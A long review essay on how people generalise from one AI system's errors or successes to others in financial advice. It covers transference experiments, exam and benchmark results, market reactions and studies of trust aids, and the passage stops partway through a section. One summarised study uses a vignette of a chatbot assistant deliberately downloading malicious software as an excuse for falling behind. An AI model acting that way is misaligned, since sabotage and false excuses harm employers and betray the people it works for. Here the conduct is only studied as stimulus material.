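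In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether people generalize one algorithm's error to other algorithms, using 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. Participants read about a government error, which the researchers attributed at random to an algorithm or a person. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a different algorithm or a different person was to make the same kind of error.

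The first study used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants who read that an algorithm had made the cut rated an algorithm in Kentucky 5.32 on average, while those who read that a person had made it rated a person in Kentucky 4.84. The gap ranged from about half a point to one point in 12 of the studies, which covered unemployment benefits, fraud checks and other government work. The thirteenth repeated the first study with Arkansas residents.

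Knowing more about technology didn't seem to help. People who worked or had trained in computing showed about the same gap as the general public. In another study, people who scored high on a 16-question test on AI and algorithms showed the effect as much as those who scored low. But the gap was clear only among people whose discomfort with new technology scored above 3.17 out of 5, a little below the average of 3.41.

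The researchers think people see AI systems as one uniform group but see other people as individuals. To test this, they asked participants how similar the algorithms or people doing such work were to each other. Participants rated algorithms 5.60 out of 7 for similarity and people 4.46. In the statistical analysis, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in that study. This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure. Someone who has just said that another algorithm will fail too may call the algorithms similar to be consistent.

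A rival explanation is that people excuse a human mistake as a bad day but see an algorithm's mistake as built in. The researchers found no support for this, but it may still be right, because they asked whether the algorithm or person had done the task for internal or external reasons, not why the task had gone wrong.

The researchers got stronger evidence by telling some participants that different states use different contractors, so the algorithms have little in common. This lowered the rating for another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer clearly different from the 4.45 for another person. If participants had simply disliked algorithms, the message should have made little difference. However, the researchers also told them outright that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which comes close to telling them not to generalise.

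Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants rated a second algorithm 5.39 if it would decide alone, but 4.30 if it would only assist a person who made the final decision. They may have stopped seeing the algorithm as part of a uniform group, as the researchers suggest, or expected the person to catch its mistakes.

None of the studies in the main paper included a group that read about no failure. The ratings therefore don't show how much the news changed participants' views, and some of the gap could reflect what they already expected of algorithms and people.

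### Does it happen with chatbots and money?

These studies predate ChatGPT, and none was about financial advice. The closest was about a federal agency that handles complaints about mortgages, credit cards and other financial products. People who read that its algorithm had mishandled most complaints were less willing to complain to a state agency that used an algorithm than people who read the same about human staff. The errors in the studies were also clear-cut, and Longoni and colleagues leave open what happens when it is debatable whether a decision was wrong, as it is with much financial advice. If a chatbot recommends 60% in shares, an adviser who would recommend 50% may count that as a failure, while another adviser would not.

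*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested a similar reaction with an imaginary chatbot, although the fault was immoral conduct rather than bad advice. Participants read about a chatbot or a human assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Unlike the government studies, this one had a comparison group, which read about an assistant that did nothing wrong. Participants who read about the chatbot's misconduct rated chatbot assistants in general as more likely to behave immorally than the comparison group did, by 1.19 points on a seven-point scale. The equivalent increase for human assistants was 0.82 points, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

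In a second experiment, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". This time, the AI's misconduct damaged opinions of all AIs, but the human's didn't damage opinions of all humans. The comparison seems a little unfair, because the participants have met thousands of humans and are human themselves. An adviser judging chatbots would more naturally compare them with other advisers. That is closer to the first experiment, where people generalised about humans too.

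More recently, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in different settings for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, and again found that people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human errors. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If they are right, telling an adviser that companies keep replacing their models might reassure her more than telling her that the models differ.

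None of these experiments tested whether a wrong answer about a pension from one chatbot lowers confidence in another. Researchers could show advisers such an answer, attribute it to ChatGPT or to a human planner, and then ask how confident they are in Claude or a different planner. They would also need a group that saw a correct answer.

### Who normally does the job?

Financial advice has traditionally been a job for people, and that may make a chatbot's mistakes look worse. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this idea in two studies with 1,199 people. In the first, participants read that a college's normal method of judging applications was either a human admissions officer or an algorithm. The college had used that method for ten years, 85% of the industry used it and the system depended on it. Participants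 then read that the college had tested either the officer or the algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. In both versions, the test missed 16 of the 30.

When humans were the norm, participants rated the algorithm's mistakes 0.78 points more serious than the human's on a six-point scale. When algorithms were the norm, the difference fell to 0.31, mostly because participants judged the human's mistakes more harshly. Their ratings of the algorithm's mistakes fell by only 0.10.

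The effect on what people would use in future was much larger. The second study repeated the experiment with loudspeaker quality control, where the human or algorithm missed 12 of 30 defective loudspeakers.

| Task and usual method | Would still recommend the human who made the mistakes | Would still recommend the algorithm that made them |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, humans usual | 55.5% | 10.8% |
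| Admissions, algorithms usual | 18.0% | 19.3% |
| Loudspeakers, humans usual | 48.3% | 6.0% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms usual | 7.2% | 30.7% |

Preferring the usual method can be reasonable. If most of an industry has used something for ten years, it probably works tolerably well, and replacing it costs money. The participants also knew nothing about how the untested method would have done, so the usual method's popularity was useful evidence. But the finding suggests that people may become more forgiving of chatbots' financial mistakes simply because more people use them, even if the chatbots don't improve. The researchers caution that acceptance in one area may not carry over to another. For example, somebody who relies on AI for directions may still refuse its help with a pension.

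These studies measured reactions to the method that had failed, so they don't show whether familiarity also makes people less likely to blame other algorithms.

### When one failure should count against the next product

Thinking less of all chatbots after one fails can be perfectly rational. Suppose an adviser expects chatbots to answer 80% of pension questions correctly. She tests one thoroughly, and it answers only 50% correctly. What she should now expect from a different chatbot depends on how much of what makes these products good or bad is common to all of them. If r stands for that fraction, then

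new estimate = old estimate + r × (observed score − old estimate)

The observed score is 30 points below what she expected. If r is 0.2, she should lower her estimate for the next chatbot by 6 points, to 74%. If r is 0.8, she should lower it by 24 points, to 56%. If r were 0, she would have no reason to change her estimate, and if it were 1, she could skip the second test. These figures are illustrative, and none of the studies described here measured r for financial chatbots.

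The formula works because a low score can come from something all the products share or from something peculiar to this one. The adviser can't tell which from a single score, so she blames the shared cause in proportion to how much it usually affects scores.

The calculation assumes her test was long enough to measure the first chatbot accurately. If she asked only a few questions and thinks half the shortfall was bad luck, she should halve the adjustments. Her estimate for the next chatbot would then be 77% if r is 0.2 and 68% if it is 0.8. If she asked only one question and the answer was wrong, she should hardly change her estimate.

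Failures by several products are better evidence than a failure by one. If three chatbots all score 50%, the adviser should multiply the shortfall by 3r / (1 + 2r) instead of r. Her estimate for a fourth is then about 67% if r is 0.2 and 52% if r is 0.8. The two extra tests lower her estimate by 7 points at the lower r but only 4 at the higher one, because tests of very similar products mostly give her the same information.

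The formula also implies that generalising more from algorithms than from people is a mistake only if algorithms aren't more alike than people are. In their government studies, Longoni and colleagues argue that agencies' systems are unlikely to be similar, since agencies build their own or hire different contractors. That argument is weaker for chatbots, because many products run on models from a few companies.

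Models from different companies may also share mistakes. A blog post, *We're All Wrong in the Same Places*, describes a comparison of more than 350 models. When models got the same question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The best models agreed on wrong answers most often. The 60% figure measures which mistakes models make, not how many, so it isn't an estimate of r. But agreement between two chatbots should reassure a client less than agreement between two people who have never met. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) raises a related concern about hiring, where a job candidate's prospects depend on the algorithms of every company that might hire them.

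### Which faults do products share?

A single value of r is a simplification, because some faults are common to many products and others are specific to one. The tests described earlier include several kinds of fault.

| Source of the fault | Example | Where else to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| A habit common to many models | All seven models in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues changed their advice sharply when only the client's stated attitude to risk changed | Most products that run on similar models |
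| One model's weakness | GPT-4o missed the right retirement budget by about $228,500 | Other products that run on GPT-4o |
| Missing data | Without access to a user's accounts, ChatGPT gave generic tips on saving | Any product without the same data |
| The way the tester asked | Google AI Mode left 27 of 46 estate-planning questions unanswered, probably because they arrived in one batch | Perhaps not even the same product, if the tester asks one question at a time |

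An adviser can often narrow down the source of a fault in a few minutes. She can supply the missing fact and ask again to see whether the chatbot lacked information. If the answer is still wrong, she can try the same question on a product that runs on another company's model. If that product fails in the same way, this suggests the fault is common, while a correct answer shows that at least one product doesn't have it.

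These comparisons cover only products on sale now. Even a fault that every current product shares may be absent from later models, so r can be high between current products but low between current and later ones.

### The same leap from a success

People also infer too much from success. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, observe that people see language models write poems and answer intricate questions, and so wrongly assume that the models won't make mistakes in simple arithmetic. They judge how well a product will do one task by how well it did another. A client does this if a chatbot explains pension tax clearly and she then trusts its calculation of her own bill.

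The formula applies equally to good and bad surprises. If the adviser had expected 50% and her first chatbot had scored 80%, her estimate for the next one should rise to 56% with an r of 0.2, or to 74% with an r of 0.8.

Investors drew a much broader conclusion from one product on 10 February 2026. Bhandari reported for Reuters, in *US brokerages fall as AI-driven rout extends to financials*, that shares in American brokerages fell after Altruist, which provides brokerage services and software to financial advisers, launched new tax-planning features. The features were part of Hazel, Altruist's AI platform, and produced personalised tax strategies from documents such as tax returns, pay slips and notes of client meetings.

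By the end of the day, Charles Schwab had lost 7.4% of its value, LPL Financial 8.3% and Raymond James 8.8%, while the S&P 500 index fell only 0.3%, according to *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*. The falls spread to Britain that week, where shares in the wealth manager St James's Place dropped 13%, as Giannotti (2026) reported in *What is Altruist?*

Hazel's new features were a tool for advisers, not a substitute for them. dwealth.news' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 2/17/26)* (2026) called the launch "kind of innocuous", because advisers had been able to buy similar tools for years, but said it had helped to wipe more than $20 billion off wealth-management shares in a day. Jason Wenk, chief executive of Altruist, which sells Hazel, drew the broadest conclusion, telling Reinicke and Torrence in *Wall Street's new trade is dumping stocks in AI's crosshairs* that the architecture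 behind Hazel "can replace any job in wealth management".

The size of the falls doesn't prove that investors agreed with him. Suppose a share is worth $100 if advisers keep their fees and $50 if AI halves the company's profits. An investor who sees a 10% chance of the bad outcome will pay $95. If a product launch raises her estimate to 25%, she will pay $87.50, about 8% less, even though she still thinks advisers will probably keep their fees. Such a large change of mind is harder to justify when the product is a tax tool much like existing ones.

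Investors may have been reacting to more than Hazel. Insurance brokers' shares had fallen the day before, after another company launched an app that used ChatGPT to compare car insurance. New tools from Anthropic had set off a wider fall the previous week. One market strategist told Bhandari that traders "sell first and ask questions later". A trader who expects others to sell can profit by selling before they do, whatever she thinks of the technology.

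Investors who took the tax tool as a sign of more capable products to come were right about that. By September, Hazel had an agent that produced whole financial plans in minutes, according to *Altruist's Hazel builds AI agent to create financial plans in minutes* (Randall, 2026). The fund manager Vanguard had agreed to buy Altruist for $4 billion. But the agent's success doesn't show that clients will stop paying for advice. InvestmentNews' *Altruist launches AI financial planning agent* (2026) presents it as a challenge to eMoney, RightCapital and MoneyGuidePro, which supply planning software to advisers. A product can threaten those companies while making advisers more productive.

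LPL's shares were still down 21% for the year at the start of July, as Kelly (2026) reported in *AI fears dog broker-dealer shares in 2026*. That shows the worry lasted, but not that it was correct. In September, LPL and Schwab each lost more than 6% in a day as consumers took up Meta's Muse application. An analyst quoted by Kelly in *Fear of Meta's Muse whacks share prices of financial advice firms* said that no single AI agent was upending the industry overnight, but that a series of launches had made its future more uncertain. This argument is sounder than one based on Hazel alone, because several companies' products are better evidence about the technology than one company's tax tool.

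## How much do today's products reveal about the technology?

Several times since 2023, researchers have found that chatbots fell short on a financial exam, and newer models have then passed it within about two years. The researchers were usually right about the products they tested, but their results became misleading when people treated them as limits on AI in general. Judging AI by a single current product can mislead in the same way, because products on sale in the same week can differ as much as successive versions of one product.

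### Exam verdicts that expired

On the financial literacy test described earlier, the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, scored 34 points below the paid version, which used GPT-4. The gap was smaller in *How Much Does ChatGPT Know about Finance?* (Fairhurst and Greene, 2025), which used questions from the exams that Americans take before selling securities or giving investment advice. According to Verdickt's article on the study in the trade publication Investment Officer, GPT-3.5 got just over 63% of the multiple-choice questions right and GPT-4 got about 84.5%.

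GPT-4 was less accurate on specialised matters such as a client's tax status or insurance cover. Washington State University's *ChatGPT errors show it cannot replace finance professionals, yet* quotes Fairhurst as saying that it was "far too early" to worry about ChatGPT taking over finance jobs completely. The headline was right to include "yet", because OpenAI had already released a newer model, GPT-4o, when the journal published the study in November 2024.

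Part of the free version's weakness was also easy to fix. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on examples of correct answers and explanations, it came close to GPT-4's accuracy, and its explanations resembled those of human professionals more closely than GPT-4's did. Someone who tested only the free version could have mistaken a lack of suitable training for a limit of the model.

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, which many investment professionals hold, requires three exams. *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mock versions of the first two. GPT-3.5 scored at most 63% on Level I and 48% on Level II, while GPT-4 reached 75% and 61%. Guessing would score 33%. The CFA Institute doesn't publish its pass marks, so the researchers estimated them, partly from candidates' Reddit posts. They put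 the pass mark at 70% overall for Level I and 60% for Level II, with a minimum score in every topic.

They concluded that GPT-3.5, which they called "ChatGPT", would probably fail both exams, while GPT-4 had "a decent chance" of passing if the user prompted it well.

By July 2025, several models could pass mock versions of Level III of the CFA exam, which includes essay questions. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with 79%, against an estimated pass mark of 63% to 65%. Three of the researchers worked for GoodFin, a financial-technology company, and an AI graded the essays, but the marking doesn't seem to have been generous. A certified human grader who marked 989 of the answers gave an average of 5.6 points more than the AI did.

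Five months later, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I, and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II. The researchers also gave the same questions to older models, so an easier exam can't explain the improvement. The table shows how many questions each model got wrong when told to reason step by step.

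| Model (date of version) | Level I, wrong out of 540 | Level II, wrong out of 176 | Level II ethics only, wrong out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 192 | 91 | 13 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 103 | 53 | 6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 51 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025) | 16 | 14 | 5 |

GPT-3.5 failed again, as Callanan and colleagues had predicted. Their judgement still holds for that product, but no longer for AI in general.

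Some of the improvement may come from memory. The mock exams were behind a paywall, but people may have discussed the questions online, and newer models have had more chance to learn from those discussions. However, this effect would have to be very large to explain a fall from 192 errors to 16.

The models improved much less on ethics than on the rest of Level II. Between GPT-4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, errors on the 24 ethics questions fell only from 6 to 5, while errors on the other 152 questions fell from 47 to 9. In one ethics question, an analyst and his supervisor had built a portfolio model for their own use. They offered it to their employer, who didn't want it, then sold it elsewhere and told the employer. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules by not getting written consent first, but the official answer was that neither had. With only 24 questions, the pattern could partly be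 chance, but it matters because applying rules to a person's circumstances is a large part of what advisers do.

### Finance tests in autumn 2026

The first two CFA exams no longer separate the best models well, and testers have moved on to longer tasks. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests models on the work that junior investment-bank analysts do with company filings. Each model can search the web and official filings, use a calculator and work for up to two hours. An answer that gets an essential fact wrong receives no credit. At the end of October, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, had scored 43.0%.

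Scores varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The best model scored 84.8% on analysing company earnings, but the best score on building financial models was 34.5%. Even the top model gave a completely correct answer only a little more than half the time. None of these tasks is household advice, and pensioners rarely need analysis such as a comparison of two hardware chains' inventories.

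Comparing scores from different editions of such a test can hide progress. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.4% on the harder edition in October, about 14 points above Claude Opus 4.7's 51.5%. The best models' gain would look like one point if Gemini 4 Argon's score were compared with the 64.4% that put Claude Opus 4.7 in the lead in June, on an earlier and easier edition.

Even careful summaries go out of date quickly. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a software vendor's guide for buyers, gave the top score on the harder edition as 60.6% at the end of August. Within two months, Gemini 4 Argon scored nearly five points higher. The guide also describes a test of complete research reports in which professional analysts still outscored AI, 2.84 to 2.31 on a four-point scale.

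The *Finance & Accounting Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines tests of business knowledge, reasoning and office work, among other things. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a score of 59, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Artificial Analysis already lists GPT-6 Astra as deprecated and recommends its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Free, paid and simply old

Many people form their opinion of AI from a version well behind the best. In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that people's understanding of AI increasingly differed depending on which products they used and for what. He observed that ChatGPT's free voice mode failed at very easy questions, while OpenAI's best paid programming tool could work for an hour and reorganise an entire code base. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted him, pointed out that the voice mode ran on a much older and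 weaker model than its users might expect. When asked, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had noticed something similar in December 2023. Nearly everyone in his audiences said they had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost nobody had used GPT-4. In a passage that Willison quotes, Mollick suggests that most people were unimpressed because OpenAI gave away the "bad" AI, while people who used the advanced version were impressed.

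Karpathy gives two reasons why AI got better at programming so fast. A computer can check whether a program works, so developers can train models by rewarding success, and businesses pay well for the result. By the same reasoning, AI should improve faster at financial tasks with checkable answers, such as calculating a retirement budget, than at judging whether a nervous client will stick to a plan. Brilliant programming and a clumsy voice mode are therefore both weak evidence about whether AI can give good financial advice.

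Mollick's complaint is less true of free ChatGPT in late 2026, at least for some financial work. On the harder edition of the Vals AI analyst test, the free model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 49.9%. GPT-6 Sol, which most paying users got, scored 49.1%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.5%. Each question cost $0.12 with Luna, $2.12 with Sol and $6.82 with Astra. The gap between Luna and Astra is wider on Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), which also covers programming, law and tax. Luna scored 50.3% on that index and Astra scored 63.6%.

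These results come from the models using Vals AI's tools, not from ChatGPT. Luna took about 15 minutes per question on the analyst test, far longer than most people wait for an answer in ordinary chat. Even if the free model is nearly as good as the paid one under those conditions, it may still give worse answers in the free product.

### One model, two chatbots

Two products can behave very differently even when they use the same model. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) built chatbots on GPT-4o to discuss common misconceptions, such as the belief that past performance predicts future returns. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing that all ten were misconceptions. Each then explained why they believed the statement they agreed with most, and rated it again at the end.

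In the main experiment, the researchers analysed answers from 721 people in four groups. The first group talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds about a misconception. The second discussed the misconception with a chatbot without that instruction. The third wrote down their reasons without a chatbot, and the fourth did an unrelated task. Compared with the fourth group, people who talked to the correcting chatbot moved about 49 points away from the misconception. The other two groups showed no detectable change on average.

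The chatbot that only discussed the belief also made some people more certain of it. After the unrelated task, 10.8% of people moved at least five points further towards the misconception. The share was about 20% among those who wrote down their reasons and 27.6% among those who discussed the belief with the chatbot. The correcting chatbot caused no such increase. Someone who had tried only one of these chatbots could easily have concluded that AI in general reduces financial misconceptions or makes them worse, depending on which one they used.

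GPT-4o's own answers to these questions were inconsistent. When the researchers asked it five times whether it agreed with each statement, it agreed on average with several of the misconceptions. Ross and colleagues instructed their correcting chatbot to persuade and gave it finance professors' reasoning to work from, which supplied some of the expertise that the ordinary model had not used reliably.

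The two groups aren't fully comparable. Only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns, and the researchers excluded people who sent it fewer than three relevant messages. They kept 76% of that group but 99% of the other chatbot's group. This probably exaggerates the effect but can't explain all of it, because the average shift would still have been about 37 points even if none of the excluded people had changed their minds.

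In a separate experiment with 239 participants, the correction was still detectable ten days later. But all the results are based on what participants said they believed, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone invested differently. The chatbot that was not instructed to correct people may also differ from ChatGPT as sold, although So described it as "off-the-shelf" when he presented the research.

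In a third experiment, the correcting chatbot shifted beliefs by 54 points when it matched its arguments to the person's financial knowledge, but by only about 26 points when it pitched them well below that level. People also rated the chatbot as less competent when its arguments were too basic. Arguments pitched above their level worked about as well as matched ones. The model was the same in every case, so a company that tells its chatbot to keep everything simple could lose half the benefit without knowing why.

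### Some suppliers' models guess far more than others'

"AI makes things up" is a common reason for not trusting it with money. How true this is depends heavily on the supplier. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests whether models recall facts about business, law, health and other subjects. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know:

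hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and still make few errors overall.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of answers right, and a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. So it must have got about 22% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon was less accurate but had a higher net score, 54. Its hallucination rate was 11%, so it must have got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

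For every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would give about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. That may be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but it is unlikely for someone about to transfer a pension. A chatbot that can look up facts may also guess less often than these scores suggest.

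Rates this low are new. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to get its hard questions wrong than right. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's best model, had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*. Artificial Analysis has since removed the easiest questions, so the 88% and Gemini 4 Argon's 4% aren't strictly comparable, but that change could hardly explain such a large fall.

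Models from different suppliers also perform differently on tax questions. The Vals AI results for 25 November 2026 include a test of difficult questions about American corporate tax, which the models must answer with legal sources.

| Model | Company filings | Financial models in Excel | Corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 68.6% | 76.5% | 54.9% |
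| Qwen 4 Max | 66.7% | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.7% | 76.0% | 24.3% |

The four models look fairly similar in the first two columns but not in the third. The tax scores also cluster by company. Google's four leading models scored between 49% and 55%, Anthropic's three between 32% and 45%, and OpenAI's four between 21% and 25%. How each company trains its models, or how the models search for sources, probably affects these scores more than which of the company's models one picks. An adviser who tried hard tax questions on several OpenAI models might think she had tested AI thoroughly, even though she had mostly tested one supplier. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini also differed when they chose portfolios for the same private-banking clients.

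### Clients can only use what exists

A critic can accept all of this and reply that clients use a particular product as it is at the time, with its faults, rather than "the technology". If a client makes an irreversible pension transfer on bad advice in 2026, a better model in 2027 won't help her. A competitor's model that would have got the answer right is no use to her either, unless she knows which company makes it and can tell the good answer from the bad one.

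This reply is correct, and it justifies many refusals to use chatbots. An adviser who has tested a product on her clients' usual questions and found it unreliable should tell them not to depend on it, and she doesn't need a theory about what AI can do in principle to say so. Her warning applies to that product until someone tests a newer version.

Other decisions do depend on the technology. A firm signing a five-year software contract, a regulator writing rules and a student deciding whether to become a planner all need to estimate what later products will do. The latest chatbot's faults are only a starting point for that estimate, and how quickly earlier faults disappeared is also evidence.

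A model's test result doesn't automatically apply to a commercial product that uses the model, and AllMind does not treat it as evidence about the product. The product may add good data and careful checks, or bad instructions and a time limit.

### Why a pass is not advice

An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has an agreed answer, whereas a client may not know which facts are relevant. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* adds that people seeking financial advice often don't know the basic terms, while people choosing a film usually do. Fairhurst concluded from his licensing questions that "passing certification exams is not enough", as he told Washington State University. The journal's summary of his study with Greene describes the use of such models as "task specific, not job specific".

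In an example from Live Science, 63-year-old Suzy asks a chatbot when to start drawing Social Security, the American state pension. It recommends claiming now and explains why, but it may not have accounted for her spouse, who is younger and in poor health. A surviving spouse can inherit the larger of a couple's two benefits, so the best date depends partly on how long each of them is likely to live. A model could pass any exam on this rule and still give Suzy bad advice because it didn't request information about her spouse.

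There is some evidence that exam scores improve faster than advice. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, errors on the CFA Level II questions fell from 46 to 13, but in Schlosky and Raskie's small comparison of the two models, little besides the arithmetic improved. A multiple-choice exam would hardly reveal faults such as GPT-5.2's failure to rebalance portfolios.

Exams still matter because a model that confuses a tax credit with a tax deduction can't advise anybody safely. The table of CFA errors shows that such gaps in knowledge have become much rarer, but passing an exam removes only one of the reasons for distrust.

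### Faults that a new version may not fix

People will keep asking vague questions whichever model they use, and no model can deduce a mortgage rate that nobody has mentioned. But a better model can prompt the user for the rate, and one with access to the client's accounts may not need to. So although the user is partly at fault, a product can make up for much of what the question leaves out.

Accountability is different, because it depends on law and contracts. If a chatbot's supplier accepts no responsibility for its advice, making the model more accurate doesn't help a client claim compensation when something goes wrong. But this too is a limit of present products and the companies behind them, not of the technology. A licensed firm could offer a chatbot's advice under its own name and accept a duty to the client, as American robo-advisers already do.

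Clients also learn slowly whether advice was good, whether it came from a chatbot or a person. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after paying. A mistaken tax decision may stay hidden until an audit, and a bad withdrawal plan may do no visible damage until markets fall. Better models would make fewer such mistakes, but clients would still find them just as hard to notice.

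Some critics attribute chatbots' mistakes to how the models work. In April 2025, Mind Matters asked four chatbots for the first-year return on buying a home to live in. All four left out the rent the owner would save, so they reported losses of 6.68% to 16.33%. The site explained such failures by saying that models produce text from word patterns, while advisers learn through education and experience.

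The models' shared mistake on the home-buying question is decent evidence of a weakness common to models of that time. Blaming the mistake on learning from patterns in text is less convincing, because the same explanation would apply to questions that models now get right. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro both learned that way, but GPT-3.5 made 12 times as many errors on the same Level I exam. Putting the home-buying question to a current model would help test whether the mistake is built in.

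### "The next version will fix it"

Defenders of AI can make an equally bad argument by blaming any failure on the current version and promising that the next one will succeed. If that one fails too, they can repeat the promise, so no result could ever count against their position.

Newer models aren't always better, even on average. On the Vals AI analyst test, GPT-6 Luna scored 49.9%, down from 55.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and GPT-6 Sol scored 49.1%, down from 53.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote better essays on CFA Level III than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its best score on the multiple-choice questions was 82%, compared with 86% for the older model. A company may give up some accuracy on one task to make a model faster, cheaper or better at other tasks.

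Published retests may also exaggerate how often claims about AI's limits become outdated. Researchers like to retest models where they expect a striking improvement, and a pass makes a better title than another failure. Nobody has compiled a complete list of past claims about what AI can't do in finance and checked how many still hold.

A promise about the next version becomes useful once it includes a date and a test. For example, someone could predict that by December 2027 the free version of ChatGPT will correctly answer at least 95 of 100 pension questions that an independent adviser writes and seals today. Sceptics who think AI will never manage this can accept the same test.

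Callanan and colleagues did part of this in 2023 by publishing the scores they would count as a pass. Patel and colleagues applied the same thresholds to Levels I and II two years later. Without those thresholds, sceptics could have said that the exam had never been a serious test, and enthusiasts could have claimed that GPT-4's borderline result was a pass.

### When the wrong product gets the credit

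People make the opposite error when they trust a weak product because a strong one did well, and they may trust it even before hearing of any success. Participants in the study by Niszczota and Abbas guessed, on average, that GPT-3.5 had scored 79% on the literacy test, but the variant they were judging had scored 66%. Those who considered themselves less knowledgeable about finance, and so were less likely to notice a mistake, relied more on its advice in the savings problem, giving it an average weight of 0.74, compared with 0.59 among the others.

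Suppose a client reads that AI has passed all three CFA exams, then asks ChatGPT's voice mode, as it was in April 2026, about her investments. If the model behind it performed like GPT-4o, it would get about 26% of the Level II questions wrong, compared with 7% for GPT-5. The headline would be true, but the product she was using would have more than three times the error rate of GPT-5, one of the models that passed all three exams.

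The same risk arises when other companies build products on small, cheap models. On the Vals AI analyst test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 31.0% and GPT 5.4 Nano 38.2%. A bank could run its assistant on either, and its customers might know only that it used "Claude" or "GPT". But a cheap model can also score well. GLM 5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 57.9% at $0.10 per question, beating GPT-6 Astra, which cost $6.82.

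The best scores also come from conditions that few clients get. On that test, Gemini 4 Argon took about 16 minutes and cost $4.38 per question on average. A free chatbot that replies in a few seconds has probably not done as much processing, even if it has the same brand name.

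## What helps people follow good AI advice and reject bad?

Researchers, regulators and professional bodies have proposed many ways to help people use AI advice well, including practice, accuracy labels, warnings, disclosure and checklists. Some of these increase trust in AI and others reduce it, but either change is of little use unless people also make better decisions.

### Forty rounds of practice

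The German researchers who offered students a robo-adviser had earlier tested whether experience makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 143 students to forecast 40 times whether a share would rise or fall. Each time, students could make the forecast themselves or leave it to an algorithm, and they earned 50 cents if the forecast was right.

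The students knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time. They also knew the formula behind the price and could have matched the algorithm with a pocket calculator, but only five did. A student could expect to earn €10 by guessing every time and €14 by always using the algorithm.

After each round, the students saw the result, their earnings so far and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm. They used the algorithm for 25.2% of forecasts in the first five rounds and 51.1% in the last five. Nearly all of the increase came in the first 20 rounds. If students were right half the time when they decided for themselves, their overall accuracy rose from about 55% to 60%, a third of the way to the algorithm's 70%.

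Luck makes this kind of learning slow. Over five rounds, someone who guesses has about a 36% chance of doing at least as well as an algorithm that is right 70% of the time. Over 40 rounds, the chance is about 4%. A client deciding when to draw her pension makes that decision only once, and may wait decades for the result.

The experiment had no group without feedback, so some students may simply have grown tired of deciding. The algorithm was also the better choice in every round, so the students never had to learn when to reject it. In the Osaka study described earlier, practice made people less willing to use an algorithm, whether it was good or bad.

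### Telling people how accurate a system is

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested whether accuracy labels could replace slow learning from experience. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions, ten about whether to approve a loan and the rest about spotting fake hotel reviews and skin cancer. For each decision, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems.

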